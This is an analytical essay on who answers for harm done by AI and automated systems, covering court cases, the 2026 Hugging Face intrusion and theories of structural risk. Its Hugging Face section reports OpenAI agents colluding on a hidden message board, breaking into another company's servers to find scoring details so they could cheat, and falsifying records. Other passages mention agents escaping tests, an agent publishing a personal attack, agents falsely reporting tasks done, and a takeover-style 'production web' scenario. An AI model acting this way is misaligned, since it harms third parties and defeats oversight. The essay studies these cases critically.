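Regulators brought no case against the fund company. The one person convicted was Navinder Singh Sarao, who traded from his parents' house in west London. His software placed large sell orders that he meant to cancel, which made other traders think prices were about to fall. He pleaded guilty in 2016 to wire fraud and "spoofing", the term for placing such orders. In 2020 a judge sentenced him to the four months he had already spent in jail and a year of home detention. He also had to give up $12.9 million in profits and faced a civil penalty of $25.7 million.

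The economists Eric Aldrich, Joseph Grundfest and Gregory Laughlin reconstructed the day's trading and concluded that Sarao's orders were highly unlikely to have caused the crash. He had switched his program off a few minutes before prices reached their lowest point. He was culpable for deceiving other traders over several years, but his conviction does little to show who or what was responsible for the crash. Prosecutors found a person who had lied, as they did with Serageldin after the sub-prime crisis, but the interaction between the other firms' programs was not treated as anyone's crime.

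In the second case, prosecutors charged Rafaela Vasquez, the person closest to the harm. On 18 March 2018, she was the only person in an Uber test car driving itself in Tempe, Arizona, when it killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing her bicycle across a road at night. Vasquez was looking at her phone. The National Transportation Safety Board found that the system had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact but kept changing its classification of her, partly because its designers had not allowed for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. Uber had disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking during automated driving and, a few months before the crash, had cut the number of people in each car from two to one.

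The Board named Vasquez's inattention as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and poor supervision of its operators among the contributing factors. In 2019 a county attorney found no basis for charging Uber. Vasquez was charged with negligent homicide in 2020. In 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment and received three years' probation. Uber had settled with members of Herzberg's family within two weeks of the death for an undisclosed sum.

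Vasquez had more control than a pure moral crumple zone would, because she could have braked if she had been watching. But managers had assigned one person to spend hours watching a machine that rarely needed intervention, a task researchers had long known people do badly. The managers' decision and her lapse both contributed to the crash, but only her lapse led to a prosecution.

### Chatbots and hiring software

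The best-known ruling on a chatbot concerns a very small refund from Air Canada. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked the chatbot on the airline's website about bereavement fares. It told him he could buy a ticket and claim the discount within 90 days. According to another page on the site, the airline did not give the discount after travel. Air Canada refused to pay.

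In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a British Columbia small claims tribunal found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called that "a remarkable submission". It held that the chatbot was part of the website, and that a customer had no reason to know that one page was more reliable than another. Moffatt received about C$812, including interest and fees.

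The decision does not bind other courts, and the "separate entity" theory was the tribunal's reading of a thinly argued defence. The tribunal's reasoning is still useful because it did not depend on who had built the chatbot or why it gave the wrong answer. Air Canada had offered customers the chatbot and had not taken reasonable care to make it accurate. Any claim the airline had against a supplier was a separate matter.

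*Mobley v. Workday*, a case in a federal court in California, concerns whether the supplier can be liable as well. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, said that he had applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's recruitment software and been rejected every time. Workday replied that it was not his prospective employer and merely sold software. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin allowed his claim that Workday had acted as the employers' agent to proceed, because he had plausibly alleged that employers delegated the traditional task of rejecting candidates to Workday's software. A company that only supplied a spreadsheet would not be an agent, because the employer would still do the rejecting. She dismissed his claim that Workday was an employment agency.

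In May 2025 she let the age discrimination claim proceed on behalf of other applicants aged 40 and over. Neither ruling decided whether the software had discriminated, but both show that using a supplier need not reduce an employer's liability, since the employer remains answerable for hiring decisions it hands to an agent.

"Agent" has a narrower meaning here than in "AI agent". Workday can be an employer's agent because it is a company, and a court can order a company to pay. Under traditional agency law, a computer program cannot be anyone's agent, although its owner may be liable for what it does. Lawyers who argue that a developer is responsible for "its agents" therefore still have to show which legal duty the developer breached.

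Mark Walters, an American radio host, sued OpenAI after ChatGPT falsely told a journalist that Walters had been accused of embezzlement. In May 2025 a Georgia judge ruled that OpenAI was not liable, partly because the journalist had seen warnings that ChatGPT could be wrong and had not believed the claim. She also found no evidence that OpenAI had been negligent or that Walters had suffered any loss.

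Two days later a federal judge in Florida let most of a case against Character Technologies proceed. Megan Garcia claimed that the company's chatbot had contributed to the suicide of her 14-year-old son. The judge also allowed claims against Google, on the theory that it had supplied a component of the product and knowingly helped the company. In January 2026 the companies agreed to settle this and several similar cases. The families avoided a trial, but the settlements left no finding on what any employee knew or how responsibility should be divided between a chatbot company and a supplier.

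### A jury divides the blame

The verdict in one driver-assistance case divided responsibility by percentage. In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla on Autopilot, which steers and controls speed but requires the driver to pay attention. He dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car ran through a junction in Key Largo, Florida, and hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and badly injuring Dillon Angulo. McGee's foot was on the accelerator, which overrode the automatic speed control. The plaintiffs argued that Tesla had let drivers use Autopilot on roads it was not designed for and had exaggerated what it could do.

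In August 2025 a federal jury assigned 67% of the fault to McGee and 33% to Tesla. It set compensation at about $129 million, of which Tesla's share was about $43 million, and ordered Tesla to pay another $200 million in punitive damages. The trial judge upheld the verdict in February 2026. Tesla had said it would appeal. McGee had already settled with the plaintiffs.

The percentages have to add up to 100 because the jury was dividing a fixed sum of compensation. Punitive damages depend on the defendant's own conduct, and the jury did not reduce them to account for the driver's carelessness. It therefore did not treat blameworthiness as a fixed sum to be divided. This is only one verdict, and Tesla had won two earlier trials in California in 2023, but it is a clear example of a court blaming both the driver and the company that designed the controls.

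### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents, AI models that could run commands and use software tools, broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI had been using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could find and exploit security flaws. Nobody had told the agents to attack another company. They ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and copied some private code and data, according to OpenAI's August technical report.

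METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated the agents' behaviour with a researcher from Redwood Research and reported the findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep each one isolated. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board between 8 and 13 July. About 700 joined the attack. They seem mainly to have been looking for information about how the test was scored, so that they could cheat.

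Many of the agents had tasks that no OpenAI model had ever solved. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the test had 198 such tasks out of 898, and that these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. The agents also divided up the work, and METR estimated that one of them sent about a tenth of all the assignments while it was active. Another agent wrote in its reasoning that it should not harm real infrastructure, then went ahead after a third posted "GO". Some agents declined to take part.

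If we count only machines, this looks like an extreme case of many hands. Probably none of the 700 agents was indispensable, so Chockler and Halpern's formula would likely give each a tiny degree of responsibility. But the people at OpenAI had made several decisions that affected all the agents.

The first group of decisions concerned how OpenAI built and supervised the test. It had trained the main model, an experimental one for internal use, to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents. It switched off the safeguards that block dangerous requests to measure what the models could do without them. It also did not monitor the agents' written reasoning during these tests, although it did so for many other activities. OpenAI later calculated that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face.

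Developers have a good reason to test models without safeguards, because they need to know how dangerous a model is before deciding how to protect the public from it. That reason does not justify omitting monitoring, which would not have affected the models' abilities. If anything, a test without safeguards needs closer supervision than ordinary use.

The other decisions concerned warnings.

| Date in 2026 | What people at OpenAI saw or did |
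|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using a message board, and cases of forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | After an alert, responders traced suspicious activity to the security test; on-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop |
| 5 July | Responders found that an internal software service had been taken over, and shut it down |
| 7 July | Security tests resumed after repairs |
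| 11–13 July | The agents broke into Hugging Face, without OpenAI noticing |
| 19–20 July | An alert led staff to the agents' activity, and then to the link with Hugging Face |

Without the restart on 7 July, the agents could not have attacked when they did. Whoever approved the restart therefore has a degree of responsibility of 1, however many agents joined the attack afterwards.

Culpability depends on what those people knew. In their favour, they had repaired the weakness they found, and the agents then exploited a different, previously unknown one. OpenAI also wrote that the leaders handling the July incident were unaware of the message board and did not see why communication between agents mattered. But by its own account, responders had identified the message board on 27 June, eight days before those leaders began their work, and another team had seen one in May. Some people in the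 company had the knowledge, but it had not reached those who needed it, as happened at NASA before the *Challenger* launch.

Scattered knowledge excuses the company less than it excuses any one manager, because the company decides how warnings are passed on. Even without knowing about the message board, the July leaders knew that something in the test had taken over an internal service, which gave them reason to ask what it had been doing. Thompson's test does not require them to have foreseen the exact route to Hugging Face.

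OpenAI wrote in its technical report that some early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response, but in its shorter post that they "should have", which comes much closer to admitting fault. Neither account identifies the people who advised against stopping the test or approved the restart, so an outsider cannot tell whether they had the authority, information or time to decide differently. OpenAI also described the agents' actions as ones "that no human directed". This is a good answer to a charge of deliberate hacking, but not to a charge of negligence, which concerns how people ran the test.

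Other people contributed less directly. The agents used flaws in another supplier's software and in Hugging Face's own systems, and some people had left their access credentials exposed online. ExploitGym included impossible tasks by accident. These are all plausible causes, but none of the people behind them had chosen to run highly capable agents without monitoring.

### Who has answered for it

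Hugging Face reported the intrusion to law enforcement before it knew who was behind it. Its chief executive, Clement Delangue, then said he strongly believed OpenAI had not acted with malicious intent, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Hugging Face has not joined the first lawsuit over the attack, according to Business Today's *OpenAI faces lawsuit over Hugging Face system breach incident*.

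The non-profit Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology (LASST) filed that suit. *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (Lotz, 2026) quotes LASST's central argument: "OpenAI is responsible for the conduct of its agents." The group relies on California's laws against computer intrusion and unfair competition. To show that it has a right to sue, it says it spent its own staff time and money dealing with the incident. OpenAI considers the case meritless, according to *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (Constantin, 2026).

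The suit relies partly on California's computer intrusion law, which punishes people who "knowingly" gain access without permission. Some agents wrote that the attack was probably unauthorised, but it is not clear that an agent's written reasoning counts as the knowledge of the company that runs it. The people at OpenAI did not know about the attack until it was over. If the court requires a human to have known, the claim may fail for much the same reason as the prosecution over the *Herald of Free Enterprise*. The unfair competition claim may be easier to prove if the court accepts that weak supervision is itself an unfair business practice.

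Public authorities have mostly chosen laws that avoid this problem. Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI to find out whether the company's oversight had broken consumer protection law (Kanchwala, *OpenAI Under Investigation Over Hugging Face Hack Tied To Cybersecurity Test*). Senator Josh Hawley sent the company 16 questions and said it was reckless to have continued testing after detecting the behaviour (Stanciuc, 2026, *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident*). Delaware's Department of Justice, which had approved OpenAI's conversion to a for-profit structure a year earlier, served its own subpoena (Baker, 2026, *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack*).

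California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 for public nuisance and unfair competition. Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* quotes his claim that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI chose to test dangerous models in a flawed environment without proper oversight. Foreseeability is the right issue to argue, because if the attack was foreseeable, it largely doesn't matter how many agents were involved or how independently they acted. Bonta would still have to prove foreseeability, and the earlier warnings are his best evidence.

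After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI said that staff who received a severe alert should pause the activity if they could not establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. California's complaint alleges that in a later incident, on 20 September, OpenAI took only minutes to detect an agent escaping from its test environment, but the run continued for another two hours before anyone intervened. These details come from IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*, and no court has tested them. If accurate, they would make it harder for OpenAI to blame poor communication between teams, because the company had by then written down who should act and how fast.

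Florida's attorney general has sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, according to National Law Review's *OpenAI Sued for AI Agent Hacks*. As chief executive, Altman has a duty to find out about serious hazards, but that does not show that he knew of the warnings in May and June, or that it was unreasonable for them not to reach him. By mid-November no court had ruled on any of these suits.

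California seeks modest penalties of up to $2,500 from each of two OpenAI entities for every violation. If a court found 80 violations, one for each incident the state says OpenAI admitted to, the total could reach $400,000. A court could count violations differently and find far more. An order to change how OpenAI tests its models would probably cost the company more than the penalties.

### OpenClaw and the claim that accountability can be impossible

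In February 2026, an agent running on OpenClaw, free software that lets a language model act on its user's behalf, proposed a change to matplotlib, a widely used programming library. Scott Shambaugh, one of the volunteers who maintain the library, rejected it. The agent then wrote and published a personal attack on him. The agent had a human-sounding name, a blog and accounts on other sites, but for over a week nobody could identify the person who had started it.

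Nguyen and colleagues used the OpenClaw incident to illustrate their theory that some arrangements make accountability unachievable "regardless of effort". They based the theory on 15 academic papers and 27 interviews with AI professionals, 13 technical, seven legal and seven concerned with social aspects of AI. They turned each of the 20 conditions they identified into a question, such as whether a specific person is accountable for bad outcomes or whether human oversight can keep up with the system. They found 17 of the 20 conditions in the incident.

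Twenty interview passages described people who build or run AI systems without knowing the standards that apply to them. None of the 15 papers discussed this problem. Scholars often wrote about companies portraying AI as too complex to control, but the professionals rarely mentioned this. A developer's ignorance of the standards is a poor excuse if anyone in that job should know them. This ignorance may also be the easiest of the 20 conditions to correct, because that mainly requires training.

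The interviews have limits as evidence. Nguyen and colleagues had conducted them for a different project, and one researcher coded all 27 transcripts, although the team discussed the results. The interviewees spoke about their opinions and experiences in general, not as witnesses to a particular harm.

The score of 17 out of 20 is less informative than it looks. Three of the questions are whether the actor is a legal person, whether the system has the characteristics of a natural person, and whether it can understand, experience or learn from consequences. If the actor is the AI system itself, most people would answer no for any system now in use, including one that a well-run hospital supervises closely, so these answers cannot distinguish a good arrangement from a bad one. Nguyen and colleagues warn that the score may be high partly because they chose OpenClaw, which they consider the most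 autonomous system with public documentation.

Their stronger claim is that accountability can be impossible, not just difficult. They allow that a different arrangement may make it possible, so the claim depends on what stays fixed. If "the arrangement" includes an unidentifiable operator, the claim is true by definition. In the actual case, nobody could identify the operator for over a week, which is a practical difficulty. Hosting companies and payment records might have revealed who it was, and courts in many countries can order companies to hand over such records.

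Nguyen and colleagues also place their conditions on a scale of how hard accountability is to achieve. At one end, existing measures are enough. Their example is responsibility spread across the members of an organisation, a problem that clear roles and good records can fix, so by their account the original problem of many hands is among the easier ones. Most conditions lie in the middle and would require new rules or incentives. Accountability is strictly impossible only at the far end, where nobody in the role has the necessary capacities. Their example is an AI system, which cannot experience punishment or remorse.

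That is a good reason not to ask the machine to answer for the harm, but a person may still be able to. One interviewee compared this to a dog bite, where the victim sues the owner, not the dog. The person who ran the OpenClaw agent could explain why they gave it so much freedom, and could face consequences for the answer. Nguyen and colleagues call this relocating accountability instead of restoring it. But if the operator chose to run the agent without supervision, they were accountable for that choice from the start.

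The claim that no individual can be held responsible would be more convincing if an agent had kept running after its operator died, on software whose many volunteer developers had acted carefully. There might then be no living person at fault. The OpenClaw incident was not such a case, though such cases may become more common.

Even OpenClaw agents often depend on people more than their reputation suggests. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) let 20 researchers interact with such agents for two weeks. The agents obeyed people who were not their owners, disclosed sensitive information and reported finishing tasks they had not finished. One disabled its own email program while trying to protect a secret. But people initiated most of the agents' actions, and the agents rarely used the functions that let them work unattended. Shapira and colleagues had also given the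 agents broad access to their machines. An owner, the provider of the underlying model and sometimes a manipulative stranger had all contributed to the failures, and each could be asked about a different decision.

The Hugging Face attack also tests Nguyen's theory. Many agents acted faster than people could follow, and nobody understood what they were doing at the time. Yet it took only four days from Hugging Face's public disclosure to connect the attack to OpenAI. The agents had run on OpenAI's computers and left records there, and Hugging Face's investigators had also found traces that pointed to the company. The OpenClaw operator was harder to find because of anonymity, not the complexity of the system.

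### Tracing a failure to one agent

Once investigators know which company ran a group of agents, they may still want to know which agent made the decisive mistake. A 2025 benchmark called Who&When measures how well language models can identify it. The benchmark contains records of failed tasks from 127 systems in which several AI agents worked together. Human experts marked the agent responsible and the decisive step, meaning the earliest mistake whose correction would have made the task succeed.

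The best method for naming the agent was right 53.5% of the time, but the best for finding the step was right only 14.2% of the time. Later methods were better at finding the step. Abduct, Act, Predict, published in September 2025, has a model explain the failure, propose a correction and predict what would have happened next. It found the right step in 47.5% of records from automatically built systems, up from 16.7% for the method it was compared with. On records from more complicated, hand-built systems, it scored 29.3%, up from 12.1%. AgenTracer, a small model trained for tracing, beat much larger general-purpose models by up to 18%. Models have improved considerably since then, so current ones can probably do better.

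These scores measure agreement with experts who had to blame a single agent, although several can cause a failure. When Du and Chen ran similar groups of models, the agent that made the error and the one that should have caught it were nearly always joint causes. A tracer that names only one of them has missed a cause, even if its answer counts as correct on the benchmark.

The Hugging Face case was also much harder than the benchmark. METR's investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, many extremely long, and had to leave much of the reading to AI agents they described as often unreliable. The agents under investigation had also looked for ways to falsify their records, and METR found small falsifications in roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated.

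Culpability, however, depended mainly on a few alerts, the staff who received them and the decision to restart the tests. An investigator could reconstruct those events without knowing which of 700 agents did what, as long as the company had kept the records and was willing to share them.

### Disclosures, settlements and unfinished cases

Much of the evidence about AI incidents comes from the companies that caused them. OpenAI published a detailed and often unflattering account, but it chose what to include. METR's investigation was only partly independent. Its researchers spent six days at OpenAI, and the scope of their work excluded the company's own investigation, so they did not assess how OpenAI's staff had handled the warnings. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, but METR stated that, except where noted, nothing important to its conclusions had been removed.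 METR took no payment, though it accepted free use of OpenAI's models worth about $400,000.

METR also admitted that its researchers knew a harsh report might discourage other developers from inviting outsiders in, and that this affected some of their drafting decisions. They stood by their findings. They deserve credit for disclosing this, but reports written under these conditions will probably be gentler than a court's.

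Voluntary disclosure also leaves incidents out. California says OpenAI had made 27 loss-of-control incidents public but told investigators about more than 80. METR had, by its own count, documented 44 cases across the major developers, including agents that escaped from tests or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. The two counts probably use different definitions, so they cannot be combined into a rate. Companies that look hard for such incidents and report them will also seem worse than companies that do neither.

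As with Vanderbilt, settlements have kept some cases from reaching a judgment, including those against Character Technologies and Google. The remaining cases include a small claims decision about an airline ticket, preliminary rulings against Workday, a failed defamation suit and a Tesla verdict that the company has contested. None involved a large group of AI agents. The Hugging Face suits could produce the first judgment in a case that does, unless the parties settle.

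## Who should answer for harm done by general AI

General AI means AI that can do most kinds of intellectual work, and today's general-purpose models and agents are the closest existing systems. It strengthens the argument that each contributor bears little blame when a system with many contributors causes harm, because it adds more contributors, each of them foresees less, and people may want to blame the machine itself.

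The number of contributors to a harm grows because agents pass work to one another. In Harvard Magazine's *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?*, Jordi Weinstock, a lecturer at Harvard Law School, describes an agent that divides one person's task among thousands of specialised subagents, which makes the chain of decisions hard to reconstruct. The agents can also be hard to count. *How to Count AIs* points out that AIs have no bodies and can copy themselves, split and merge, so a court may first have to settle which AI did the harm. But nearly all the extra contributors are machines, so a thousand subagents may not add even one person who could deserve blame.

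Harm from a general system is harder to foresee because the system has no fixed task. Developers can list most of the ways a cancer detector might fail, but they can't list all the uses of a general model, let alone how it might fail in each one. A user who gives it a broad instruction may not know what steps it will take.

An AI agent is more tempting to blame than a system like the housing market, because it can reply to a complaint and even apologise. But it has no legal duties to breach. LawAI's *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?* notes that the law imposes duties on persons, so telling an AI to follow the law is at present like telling a cow to follow it.

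General AI does not affect the rest of the argument, and the conditions for culpability stay the same.

### The responsibility gap

In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that no human would be responsible for some harms done by learning machines. He reasoned that people are responsible for what a machine does only if they have enough control over it, which includes knowing how it will behave. Somebody usually has that control over an ordinary machine. If a car's brakes fail because the factory fitted them badly, the manufacturer is responsible for the crash, and if the car works as specified, the driver is. A learning machine changes its behaviour through experience, so its manufacturer is "in principle not capable of predicting the future machine behaviour", and neither is its operator. Since neither has enough control, Matthias thought it would be unjust to hold either responsible.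 He thought it unrealistic to give up such machines, so he expected society to face a responsibility gap.

Many of today's language models do not change their internal settings after release, although agents built on them may keep notes and act on those notes later. The argument still applies to these models, because training produces behaviour that no programmer wrote into them.

The weak point is the inference that developers lack control because they cannot predict a particular action. Developers choose to release a system knowing that they cannot predict everything it will do. American law on animals treats a similar choice as enough for liability. An owner who knows that a dog is unusually dangerous must generally pay if it bites, even though nobody could have predicted whom it would bite or when. *Black Boxes, Clear Duties* (Blog of the APA, 2025) makes the same point about AI. Developers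 know that chatbots make things up, that models struggle when the world differs from their training data, and that people behave differently when they rely on automation. Because these kinds of failure are known, companies have a duty to anticipate them, watch for them and respond. Thompson's test for executives leads to the same conclusion, since it requires them to foresee only the kind of mistake, not the particular one.

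This reply leaves two sorts of case in which Matthias may still be right. First, a model might fail in a new way that no reasonable test would have revealed. Its developer would not be culpable for the failure, though it might be for releasing the model to millions of people before trying it on a few thousand. Second, the developer might know of a risk that was worth taking. Suppose a medical model saves many more patients than it harms, and its developer has taken every reasonable precaution. Some harm is foreseeable, but nobody deserves blame for it. The law can still require the developer to compensate the patients the model harms, since liability need not depend on culpability. Gaps in culpability should also become rarer as incidents accumulate, because developers can anticipate kinds of failure that have happened before.

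### Harm without a single author

While Matthias worried about one machine and the people closest to it, other writers worry about many people and machines that each behave acceptably but cause harm together. In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) called for a "structural perspective" on such risks. Analysts had usually divided AI risks into misuse, where someone uses a system maliciously, and accidents, where a system behaves in ways nobody intended. Both categories focus on the last step before the harm. From the structural perspective, changing one person's behavior often leaves the risk about the same. After an avalanche, for example, it may be more useful to ask what made the slope so steep than what set off the snow.

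According to a prominent account of the First World War, European railway timetables contributed to its outbreak by forcing governments to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all. The railways worked as intended and nobody misused them. AI could have a similar effect if it helped one country find another's hidden nuclear weapons, because the threatened country might feel pressure to strike first in a crisis.

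Their other main example, Uber's fatal test-car crash, fits the theory less well. Zwetsloot and Dafoe report that engineers switched off the emergency brake because they feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look bad beside its competitors. The engineers also felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was thought to be considering closing the unit. These pressures help explain the decision, but Zwetsloot and Dafoe also say that the brake could have prevented the crash, so a different decision could have changed the outcome even under the same pressures.

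Andrew Critch's *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021) describes a more extreme possibility, in which a process tends to reach the same result regardless of who carries out each step. Critch, an AI researcher, calls this a robust agent-agnostic process and compares it to a group walking to a restaurant. The process is robust because the others keep going if one person wanders off, and that person then catches up with them. Different people may lead at different times, which makes it agent-agnostic. Persuading the whole group to eat elsewhere can be easier than persuading one member to leave.

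Critch's main example is a story he calls the "production web". Software companies sell AI assistants that do managers' jobs better than the managers. Companies that automate make decisions and deals faster, so the others fail. Eventually a network of automated companies in mining, construction, transport and manufacturing supplies everything its members need without human help. For years people enjoy cheap goods. By the time they realise the companies no longer serve them, they depend on the companies too much to shut them down, and the companies use up the farmland, drinking water and oxygen that people need to survive.

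He then changes the details. In one version, engineers automate their jobs before managers do. In another, banks and regulators try to keep up, but companies move to countries with looser rules, and stricter countries relax theirs. Every version ends the same way because competition favours whoever produces faster.

Critch returned to the story in a paper with the computer scientist Stuart Russell. *TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023) sorts society-wide harms from AI into six types by asking about the people who built the technology. The first question is whether a unified group, such as a company or an army, is mainly accountable for the technology. If so, the next questions are whether the group expected a major impact, expected a substantial risk, intended harm, or was acting for a state. The resulting types include harm from technology whose effects were bigger than expected and harm from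 weapons used by governments. If there is no such group, the harm is classed as "diffusion of responsibility". The production web and the 2010 flash crash are both of this type.

Critch and Russell first ask whether the people involved form a unified group, and ask what they expected and intended only if they do. This order makes the production web look more innocent than it may be. If we asked the same questions about each participant in the web, some would fall under another of their types, "willful indifference", in which creators let harm happen as a side effect of seeking profit or influence. Participants can be to blame even if, as Critch and Russell put it, no one is *uniquely* accountable.

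Suppose a company's AI warns the board that skipping the weekly review will make its decisions serve people less well, and the board skips it anyway because its competitors have. The directors know about the risk and control the decision. Their best excuse is that a company that slowed down alone would fail, and the web would grow without it. They are in much the same position as Friedenberg and Halpern's fishermen, who could not have prevented overfishing individually but could have agreed on a limit together. A director therefore deserves little blame for failing to stop the web alone, but a good deal for lobbying against a rule that would have slowed every company equally.

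The story also relies on a mistake by the assistants' developers. If each company's AI did what its owners wanted, it is hard to see why it would keep making machine parts while they ran out of food and water. Critch answers that nobody really knew what goals the systems were pursuing, because developers had trained them to produce successful business practices. Selling such a system to every company in the world would be a serious and traceable fault.

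Critch adds that lawyers would struggle to bring a case against the companies, because American competition law judges harm mainly by its effect on consumers, who would benefit from low prices. This is a weakness in competition law, though a company that used up the drinking water would also be breaking other laws. Critch compares explanations in terms of agents and processes to chemistry and biology, which can both be true of the same body. He wants people to act on both kinds of explanation and does not use his theory to excuse anyone. Critch and Russell propose a regulator like the US Food and Drug Administration, because a regulator can test for and ban traces of lead that a diner could not detect in a meal.

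### Does "structural" mean that nobody was at fault?

In *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy* (2023), the machine-learning researcher David Krueger objected on moral grounds to dividing existential risk ("x-risk", a threat to humanity's survival) from AI into accidents and misuse. He thinks that most of this risk is structural, like climate change. He argued that "misuse" suggests a villain, although almost nobody wants to destroy the world, and that "accident" suggests nobody could have seen the harm coming. He expected instead that people would take a risk they knew about, or should have known about, for personal gain, and he thought that calling the result an accident would absolve them.

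Several readers replied that people get blamed for accidents all the time. Steven Byrnes, another AI safety researcher, gave the example of a driver who shuts his eyes for a dare and accidentally drives into a shop. Rohin Shah argued that "structural" sounds as if no particular person or organisation was in the wrong, whereas people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing. Krueger conceded that this was a good point but still preferred "structural", because "accident" leads people to think that developers only need to be more careful and to overlook the incentives that discourage care.

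Shah is right about how the word sounds, but it should mean what Krueger says it does. A structural account can explain why many people acted badly, or why harm followed although they acted well, but it doesn't settle which of these happened. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* treats structure as a way of looking at any risk instead of a separate category, so the Uber crash can have both structural causes and a careless decision behind it. Krueger thought even calling the decision careless was too generous to the engineers, because he found it hard to believe they had not realised that disabling the brake would make the car less safe.

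A comment on the same post uses better terms for fault, taken from criminal law. The grades range from intending a harm, to knowing it will follow as a side effect, to recklessness, to negligence. The harm is an accident in the sense Krueger dislikes only if the person could not have been expected to foresee it. These grades apply to individuals. In a single structural disaster, one executive may have known the risk, another may have negligently missed it, and a third may have had no way of finding out.

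Rob Bensinger worried that when a warning uses words such as "recklessness", researchers who don't feel reckless may conclude that it is meant for somebody else. That is a reason to judge people by what they did and what evidence they had, rather than by whether they felt reckless.

### Tracing the harm back to human choices

Grading each person's fault requires knowing who decided what. According to The Brighter Side of News' *New legal framework determines who's to blame for a rogue AI*, Martin Hilbert, a communication professor at the University of California, Davis, proposes five layers of human choice: the objective the developer sets, the training that shapes the system, where it is deployed and with what permissions, the user's instructions, and continuing care after release. For each layer, Hilbert would ask whose decision it was, whether it caused foreseeable harm that a reasonable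 alternative could have reduced, and how the law should divide responsibility.

*Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) gives an example that shows why such a map is useful. A user asks an agent called CreatorBot for a report on market trends. CreatorBot creates several ScraperBots, which copy huge amounts of copyrighted material. The copyright owners can't sue the bots, because a bot is not a legal person. The user gave a lawful instruction and did not know about the copying, and the developer can say that it sold a general tool with many lawful uses.

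With Hilbert's layers, the owners could question more decisions. The developer may have rewarded complete reports during training without penalising illegal copying. The business that deployed CreatorBot may have let it create other agents and let those agents download whatever they found. Either may have ignored earlier complaints. In each case a person could have decided otherwise, but the owners would still have to show that the copying was foreseeable.

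Mukherjee and Chang would draw these relations as a graph linking the people, companies and AI systems whose actions influenced one another. They would then use three features of each AI system as evidence about the people behind it. How strongly it pursued a goal would stand in for intent, how well it could predict consequences for foresight, and its safeguards for the care its developers took. A court would look past the AI to these people, much as it may look behind a shell company to find the owners, and the AI itself would never be a defendant.

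The evidence about safeguards is the most convincing, because people decide whether to include them. Using CreatorBot's predictions as a stand-in for its developer's foresight is riskier. If CreatorBot could predict that its subagents would break the law, its developer could probably have discovered this by testing, but that does not prove that anyone at the company knew. A court should treat this ability as evidence of negligence, not of knowledge. If lawyers used the graph to divide responsibility into percentages, the shares would depend on how many boxes someone had drawn, as they do with the Shapley value.

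Hilbert admits that his approach could be hard to enforce. Supply chains may be impossible to disentangle, companies hold most of the evidence, systems change after release, and lawsuits take years. When responsibility for a harm cannot be divided among companies, he points to the American law on cleaning up toxic waste, under which one polluter may have to pay the whole bill. He also proposes that when a foreseeable harm occurs, the company should have to show that it took adequate care. At present a missing record may help a company, but this rule would give it a reason to keep good records.

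### Developer or deployer?

The law could hold the developer, the business or person using the system, the AI itself, or an insurance pool responsible. The case for the developer is that it knows most about the model and can correct a fault for every user at once. The law can also require it to name the executive in charge of testing, as Britain's Senior Managers Regime requires banks to do for important tasks. If the developer is a large company, each employee's failing may be too minor to make the company liable, so the law must be able to combine the failings of several employees, as Britain's 2007 corporate manslaughter Act does.

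The deployer knows things that the developer does not. A hospital knows that it is using a general model to sort emergency patients, how tired its staff are, and whether anyone checks the results. It also decides what the model may do without human approval. Making the developer answer for every such decision would be unfair and would probably lead developers to forbid useful applications.

In medicine, problems arise if either the doctor or the AI's developer bears all the responsibility for harm. *Liability and Standard of Care in AI-Driven Psychiatric Practice* compares a rule that protects doctors who reasonably rely on certified AI with one that treats the AI as a tool and leaves the doctor fully liable. If reliance is a complete defence, doctors may stop thinking about the individual patient. If doctors are always liable, developers can pass on to them the risks of a system that only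 developers can inspect, and the doctor becomes a "moral crumple zone", someone who takes the blame for failures they had little control over.

Each party should answer for what it could have found out and changed. A developer should answer for known weaknesses in its model, and a deployer for using it where those weaknesses are dangerous. Ordinary users should answer mainly for what they ask for, including vague instructions they expect the model to carry out dishonestly. These duties can overlap, so more than one party may be fully at fault for the same harm.

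Some writers would leave the details to judges. Hyperdimensional's *A Legal Framework for AI Agents* argues that nobody can design rules for a technology this general from scratch, and that courts should work case by case, adapting agency law, which covers people who act on another's behalf. Judges could then develop the rules from real disputes, but only if those disputes reach judgment, and so far many of the most serious have ended in settlements. This approach also leaves companies uncertain for years about which precautions they must pay for.

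### What a precaution is worth to the developer

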